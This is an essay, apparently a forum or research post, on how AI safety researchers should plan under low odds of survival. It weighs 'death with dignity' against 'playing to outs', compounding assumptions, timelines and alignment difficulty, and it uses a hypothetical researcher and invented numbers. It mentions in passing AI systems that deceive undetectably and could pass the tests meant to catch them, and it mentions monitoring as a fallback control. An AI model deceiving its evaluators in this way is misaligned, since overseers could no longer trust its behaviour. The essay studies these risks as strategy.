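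For support, he quoted *Trying to Try*, an essay that Yudkowsky himself had written fourteen years earlier (Yudkowsky, 2008). The essay distinguishes between setting out to flip a switch and setting out to try to flip it, and it ends with "Win, or fail. There is no best." Someone who sets out to flip the switch is satisfied only when it has moved, while someone who sets out to try is satisfied with almost any plan that might move it. If she only wants to try to make a million dollars, she can spend the dollar she has left after lunch on a lottery ticket and tell herself that she did her best. Actually making the million may take three times her life savings.

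Taken literally, Yudkowsky's dignity differs from the lottery ticket, because a ticket adds almost nothing to a person's chance of a million dollars and so would earn almost no dignity by the same measure. But dignity has the same weakness as trying: a little of it is easy to get. Any plan that helps at all earns some, even a plan that probably won't be enough and so can't satisfy someone who wants humanity to survive. Ruth's detector adds six millionths of a bit, and a neglected project that saves three times as many people adds about nineteen millionths. If she stops looking once she has a dignified project, she will stay with the detector. She has to look for the project that adds the most, even after she has found a respectable one.

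*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* defends Yudkowsky, conceding that adopting dignity as a goal resembles trying to try but arguing that this is better than false optimism. But Turner wanted people to keep the old goal while accepting the true odds, not to be falsely optimistic. He pointed out that a person can feel strong and healthy without thinking that the future is rosy.

Two early replies to the 2008 essay show why its advice doesn't suit everyone. Stuart Armstrong had tried to become both a historian and a mathematician but succeeded only at mathematics. He could have gone without sleep to succeed at history, but thought this would be foolish because a half-hearted attempt is enough when giving up is a reasonable option. Nick Tarleton worried that saying "I will do X" without a high chance of success feels like dishonest overconfidence. Turner's advice avoids this problem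 because it concerns what a person looks for, not what she predicts.

Aiming for survival can also change what a person notices. If Ruth only wants to make a respectable contribution, she may spend the year making her detector more accurate. If she asks what would have to happen for people to survive, she will see that a company would also have to run the detector before release, believe the alarm, and have an alternative to releasing the model anyway. She may then discover that no company has decided what it would do after an alarm. Yudkowsky predicts this failure in his story about Olah's work. An agreed procedure for responding to alarms might be worth more than another year of improvements to the detector.

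But the vault, unlike alignment, has one door and one rescuer, so a plan either frees the mother or doesn't. Thousands of people work on AI risk, and probably none of them has a plan that would save everyone by itself. If Ruth considered only complete plans, she would reject her detector, the policy job and most other useful work. She needs a way to compare partial contributions, and she can use the expected change in the chance of survival without relying on the consolation that Turner distrusts.

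### Whether people can sense dignity

One commenter on Ladish's post thinks the framing's real advantage is that it helps people compare plans. Two plans may both seem to give humanity a 0% chance, so asking which is more likely to work doesn't help someone choose, but one may feel like three units of dignity and the other like four. The commenter suggests that people are better at detecting this difference than tiny differences in the chance of death. The commenter compares this to tidying a program without knowing where the bugs are, and accepts that the framing makes little sense to anyone who doubts that people have this ability.

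For some choices, dignity is probably easier to judge than the effect on the odds of survival. We can see that a company behaves better if it tests its models for deception more easily than we can estimate how much the testing adds to humanity's chances. But people mostly recognise dignity by signs of honesty and seriousness, which reveal little about the size of an effect. Ruth couldn't tell from a sense of dignity whether the policy job would save 16,000 people or 1,600. A sense of dignity might also lead the funder to choose project Y, which confronts the grim case directly, even though project X would save five times as many people.

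The experiments by Elga and colleagues suggest that untrained people handle low chances of survival badly, but they don't show that thinking about dignity would help. One could test this with past engineering projects with known results, such as airline changes to prevent crashes. Half the participants would say which of two projects was more likely to help, and the other half would say which was the more dignified response to a bad situation. If the second group more often picked the project that had prevented more deaths, the commenter would have a strong case.

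### Different framings for different people

Readers reacted very differently to Yudkowsky's post. One said it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. Another said they couldn't face the facts without feeling terrible, and were going drinking. Ladish found the language of dying demotivating and preferred "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games. He had also just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. Another reader defended the framing because it prepares people emotionally. If survival depends on using a lucky opportunity in a crisis, people who have already come to terms with the danger may be less likely to panic.

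Bensinger thinks these reactions reflect real differences between people. In his view, the talk of dignity helps people stay realistic, and the defiant replies help them stay motivated. He found it important to go through a period of mourning in 2017, but he doesn't think mourning is the right mood for daily work. He recommends that people try different framings and keep whichever works for them.

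That is sensible if "works" means more than feeling better. Ruth could feel calmer and get less done, or feel fired up and stop listening to criticism. She might try each framing for a month and ask a colleague to compare the work. She should also check that both lead her to the same project. If she would fund project Y when she thinks about dignity and project X when she thinks about winning, she should go back to estimating how many people each project would save.

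## Planning for the favourable case

Project X, the better choice for the funder, helps only if humanity's chances are already fairly good, which she thinks is 10% likely. This might seem to support a general policy of assuming the best. Let S be some favourable assumption, for example that somebody will solve alignment. The argument for the policy then runs:

1. If S is false, humanity is lost whatever anyone does.
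2. So our choices matter only if S is true.
3. So we should act as though S is true.

In Yudkowsky's post "Death With Dignity", an imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world. Other people have reasons to think it is doomed, but the reader wants to act as if it will work, because if it can't, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky emphatically rejects this reasoning.

The argument is right that work matters most where it can change the outcome. An architect designs a fire escape for use in a fire, even if she thinks a fire is unlikely. Similarly, all of Ruth's expected impact came from a 10% credence that the odds were even, so she had good reason to design her work for that case. But designing for a case is different from believing in it, and the belief can call for different actions, as an architect who believed the building was on fire would call the fire brigade instead of working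 on the design.

### How assumptions multiply

Yudkowsky points out that people rarely stop at one assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they tell themselves that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. He thinks that a person could use this reasoning only once, even if it were sound, and that the people who use it don't keep count.

Suppose Ruth plans her detector on the assumption that AI progress will be gradual, that present methods will still work on much more capable systems, that companies will wait for her test results, and that governments will punish any company that doesn't. She gives each of these a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 0.8% (0.3⁴). No single assumption seems outrageous, but to have the same expected value as a plan that needs only one of them, a plan that needs all four must do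 37 times as much good when it works. The assumptions may be connected, since companies are more likely to wait if governments punish those that don't. That would raise the combined chance above 0.8%, but Ruth would have to work out by how much.

Official plans can have the same weakness. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* examines Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and lists eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work. One is that AI improves at a fairly predictable pace. Another is that Google will spend enough of its computing power on alignment research, even when other uses would be more profitable. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, there would be a 43% chance that all eight held.

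The post recommends overlapping plans, in which one action still works when the condition for another fails. Google DeepMind's plan has some overlap. The company aims first to train a model with the right goals, then to limit the model's access and monitor it closely in case the training has failed. If each of the eight conditions had a fallback that worked half the time, the plan's chance of success would rise from 43% to 66%.

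Yudkowsky adds that plans look better to their inventors than they are. He says that in an untested field like alignment, something that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has a 0% chance. That is surely an exaggeration, but such errors compound when a plan has several assumptions. If each of Ruth's four assumptions has a 15% chance of holding instead of 30%, the chance that all four hold falls sixteenfold, to 0.05%.

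### Unforeseen luck

Yudkowsky expects any survivors to be people who faced their situation, improved their poor chances, and were ready when something unpredicted went well. His most basic objection is that he doesn't expect survival to come from somebody betting on a particular miracle that then happens.

If there are twenty possible strokes of luck, each with an independent 1% chance, a researcher who prepares for one of them has a 1% chance of being able to use it. If her work would be useful in any of ten, she has almost a 10% chance. This gives Ruth a reason to build a large collection of verified examples of deception, which would help whichever detection method turns out to work. A detector tuned to one company's current models would be useful in fewer cases.

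Nobody can check what surviving worlds look like, and the objection is weaker against broad assumptions. It would take a specific miracle for one particular trick to work on one particular model, but there are many ways alignment could be easier than Ruth expects, including some she hasn't thought of.

### When the assumption fails

Yudkowsky argues that desperate schemes also tend to do harm. Their inventors dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, and the schemes take people and money away from more realistic work.

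Take S to be the assumption that somebody will solve alignment, which Ruth thinks is 20% likely. On her figures, humanity has a 40% chance of surviving if somebody does (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20) and a 20% chance if nobody does. Now suppose AI companies offer safety researchers a deal. The companies will promise to adopt any working solution, and in return the researchers will stop campaigning for a halt to AI development. This is how the deal might change the chance of survival:

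| | Somebody solves alignment (20%) | Nobody does (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the deal | 40% | 20% | 24% |
| With the deal | 43% | 19% | 23.8% |
| Change in points | +3 | −1 | −0.2 |

A researcher who assumes S expects the deal to gain three points and signs it. On average, the deal actually loses 0.2 points, equivalent to about 17 million living people.

The error in the argument for assuming S is the premise that humanity is lost otherwise. Ruth thinks people have a 20% chance of surviving without a solution, and the deal would reduce that chance. When people say that all is lost unless their assumption holds, they often mean only that they can't see how else things could go well.

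To avoid this mistake, Ruth should go by expected impact, which counts both cases:

average effect = P(S) × (effect if S is true) + (1 − P(S)) × (effect if S is false)

For the deal, that is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The deal would break even if S had a 25% chance.

If none of the options has any effect when S is false, the last term of the formula is zero, so someone who assumes S will still pick the option that is best on average. But if the chance of S is only 20%, she will think that option is five times as valuable as it is, and may sacrifice too much of her health or savings for it.

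Ruth should also keep S out of her beliefs, because believing it would distort her other decisions, just as overestimating adoption would.

### Playing to outs

In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an out is a card that would still let a losing player win. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two cards from the 40 left in her deck, a 5% chance. She should make the moves that give her the best chance of winning with that card, even if they leave her defenceless without it. It does her no harm to assume the favourable case, because she loses without the card anyway and a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one.

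In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish recommends planning for the favourable case to people who expect alignment to fail, but says they should not bet on an unlikely scheme. He says they may have to spend most of their time looking for outs, such as new alignment strategies or policies that would gain time. He distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to work if humanity is to survive. Since any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, he thinks a person may reasonably work on one of them even if she doubts that the others will go right.

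By this test, Ruth can work on her detector even though she gives a solution only a 25% chance of adoption. She accounts for the risk that companies won't adopt it by counting only 25% of the impact it would have if they did. She would be relying on a comfortable improbability if she took adoption for granted and never asked companies what they needed.

Identifying the steps that every successful plan needs is harder. On Ruth's figures, humanity has a 24% chance of survival, and 19 of those percentage points come from cases in which no alignment solution is in use (0.95 × 0.20). A technical solution is essential to only one route to survival, and that doesn't show that it deserves her time.

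Joe Collman, replying to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, objected that a Magic player knows what is in her deck, whereas a researcher may be wrong that something is an out and probably knows only a few of the outs that exist. If the researcher pursues those hard, she may ruin others without noticing, as the deal with the companies would have damaged the chance of a halt. Another reader added that one out may be that the next few turns go less badly than the player fears, in which case ordinary careful play works better than a desperate gamble. This applies especially to pessimists, since one way humanity could survive is if they are wrong.

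Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard, but thought that in most futures where humanity wins, somebody will have found some. He said he knew of none, only of things that outs might require. He was less worried about dangerous plans, because people drawn to them tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. This is only limited reassurance, because the sect still killed more than a dozen people.

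Another reader objected that the advice works less well for large groups. If 100 people without shared leadership all played to their outs, the reader expected that they would often undermine each other. One group might bet that AI companies will cooperate and spend years earning their trust, while another bets on public anger and attacks everyone who works with the companies. Either plan might have helped on its own, but together they could achieve nothing.

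### Short or long timelines

People in AI safety face this kind of choice when they decide how soon to expect AI that transforms the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that several independent methods give earlier dates than before, though experts still disagree for substantive reasons. It warns that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations it describes may not be ready.

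Ruth sees an even chance that the decisive systems will arrive within three years. Suppose she can build a rough detector in six months or a thorough one in three years. These invented figures give her chances in a million of making the difference to humanity's survival:

| | Systems arrive within three years | Systems arrive later | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough detector | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
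| Thorough detector | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The thorough detector is better on average, although it has a 50% chance of coming too late. The rough one is better if the chance of early arrival is above 60%.

It also matters how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares this for three cases, in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its two authors made separate estimates, and both put the value highest for 2035, roughly 30–50% above 2027. They thought a few people were more likely to seize power if automation came very soon, and that authoritarian governments would have more influence if it came late.

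On those estimates, someone who works to prevent a takeover has more leverage in the 2027 case only if she can reduce the risk there by at least 30–50% more than in the 2035 case. Forethought thinks this is plausible for experienced people who can start immediately. It is less plausible for funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so short a time. If Ruth accepted these estimates, she would build the rough detector only if the chance of early arrival was above about two thirds. But the estimates are guesses, and Forethought says it could easily have ranked short timelines highest on a different day.

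Which timelines to prepare for can also depend on how much danger a person sees. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists considerations on both sides, including two of this kind. An optimist may think that most of the danger lies in unusually short timelines, when nobody is ready, and so prepare for those. A pessimist may prepare for long timelines instead, thinking that short ones are almost hopeless and that people will survive only if they have longer.

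The success curve explains why both can be right. Suppose Ruth puts humanity's chance of success at 8% if the systems come early and 40% if they come late, while Tomas puts it at 80% and 96%. By Ruth's estimates, a small amount of progress matters more than three times as much in the late case as in the early one. By Tomas's, it matters about four times as much in the early case as in the late one. Ruth's low odds are therefore a reason to plan for the late case, as long as she doesn't come to believe that she has more time.

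Delaney thinks the reasons for preparing for short timelines are slightly stronger overall, and suggests perhaps focusing on the date by which there is a 30% chance that the decisive AI will have arrived. People who prepare for an early date can usually change plans if it passes, but those who prepare for a late one may not have time to adjust if the AI arrives sooner. However, some work, such as building a community, takes years and can't be rushed.

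*FAQ*, an August 2026 post by the forum writer TsviBT, makes a much bolder bet on long timelines. TsviBT thinks alignment is too hard for people as they are, and wants to speed up the development of genetic methods that would let parents have more intelligent children, who might solve the problem or find a way around it. TsviBT concedes that this is almost useless if the decisive AI arrives within 15 years. But suppose the chance of arrival is 5% each year, and the work would make humanity safe in 40 years instead of 50. It would then raise the chance of survival by about five percentage points (0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰). With a 10% chance each year, the gain is still about one point.

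If the chance is 30% each year, which is closer to Christiano's estimate for the coming year, the gain falls below one in a million. TsviBT argues for longer timelines partly by claiming that AI systems are far worse than people at producing good new concepts. That claim is harder to defend now that AI systems prove major conjectures.

Still, Ruth can take the bet seriously without thinking long timelines are likely. If she has a 10% credence in the 5% yearly rate, bringing safety forward by ten years is worth about half a percentage point. If that took 1,000 careers, and more intelligent people then had a one in ten chance of making humanity safe, each career would add about 0.5 in a million, compared with 0.8 in a million from her present work. The comparison leaves out any harm, and TsviBT says the post doesn't discuss how greater human intelligence could increase the risk from AI.

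Slow research might also be useful if AI comes soon. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could hand an unfinished research programme to AIs that do research, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgment about what to study. That could help because AI models judge research proposals poorly, but the agents in Chen and colleagues' study did no better with human ideas.

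### Methods that need alignment to be manageable

Researchers face a similar choice about which level of alignment difficulty to plan for. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes an easier scenario in which AI models learn goals in ways that fit common sense. In a hard one, systems learn to deceive in ways that no test can distinguish from good behaviour, and they change so quickly and unpredictably that earlier methods stop working. Many current methods that would help in the easier scenario would fail in the hard one.

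Some researchers think the favourable case has become more likely. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, his colleague Hubinger agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned, but doesn't think this settles whether more capable ones will be. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

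Suppose Ruth gives a 10% chance that alignment will be easy enough to need no special effort, 20% that it will be manageable, and 70% that it will be very hard. The numbers below are again invented chances in a million of making the difference to survival:

| | Easy (10%) | Manageable (20%) | Very hard (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve current methods | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Improve them and publish where they fail | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
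| Campaign for a halt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The −1 represents the harm from false confidence. If Ruth can prevent that harm by showing where the methods fail, planning for the manageable case is her best option, even though she thinks that case is only 20% likely. If she can't, she should campaign for a halt. An optimist who gives the three cases chances of 30%, 50% and 20% should work on improving current methods even if they create false confidence, because that work still averages 2.3, against 0.7 for the campaign.

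A method can also include a way to find out that the favourable assumption was wrong. Under a 2025 plan on Anthropic's alignment research blog, developers would repeatedly check a model for signs of misalignment, find the likely cause, undo part of its training and try again. If they kept failing in consistent ways, they would change plans and explain as well as they could why alignment seems intractable.

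*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends spending significant time and money on finding out how hard alignment is. For instance, it is evidence of a harder problem if deception proves difficult to reduce, and of an easier one if a remedy keeps working on larger models. Such evidence is most useful if developers agree in advance what would make them stop. If alignment is hard, though, a deceptive system might pass the tests meant to reveal the difficulty.

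### The field's portfolio and one researcher's bet

A whole field can prepare for several cases at once. Bengio and colleagues call this "anytime preparedness" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose running quick projects with weaker safety guarantees alongside slower, more ambitious ones, so that the best available results are ready whenever people need them.

Suppose 5,000 researchers agree there is a 60% chance of short timelines and a 40% chance of long ones. If returns are logarithmic and success is equally valuable in both cases, one more person preparing for a case adds value in proportion to that case's probability divided by the number of people already preparing for it. The field does best when this ratio is the same for both cases, which happens when 3,000 people prepare for short timelines and 2,000 for long ones.

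People won't divide up this way if each simply chooses the more likely case. As TsviBT observes, people tend to pick the area they think most important without checking how many others have done the same. If 4,500 of the 5,000 were preparing for short timelines, one more person would add six times as much by preparing for long ones as by joining them (0.4/500 against 0.6/4,500). She should prepare for long timelines even though she thinks short ones are more likely, and she would still add more there if her skills made her only a quarter as productive.

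A researcher therefore doesn't have to divide her time to match her credences. She would probably do worse if she tried, since learning to do either kind of work well takes years. Delaney recommends that people specialise even when they agree about the probabilities, with those in AI companies and key government jobs concentrating on very short timelines and people still at school on longer ones.

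But the comparison with an investment portfolio is limited, because an investor who loses money on one share usually keeps the rest, whereas a failed AI safety project can damage other people's projects. Researchers who accepted the deal with the companies would weaken the campaign for a halt even if they had never worked on it. Before Ruth bets on an unlikely case, she should ask the people preparing for the other cases how her project would affect theirs.
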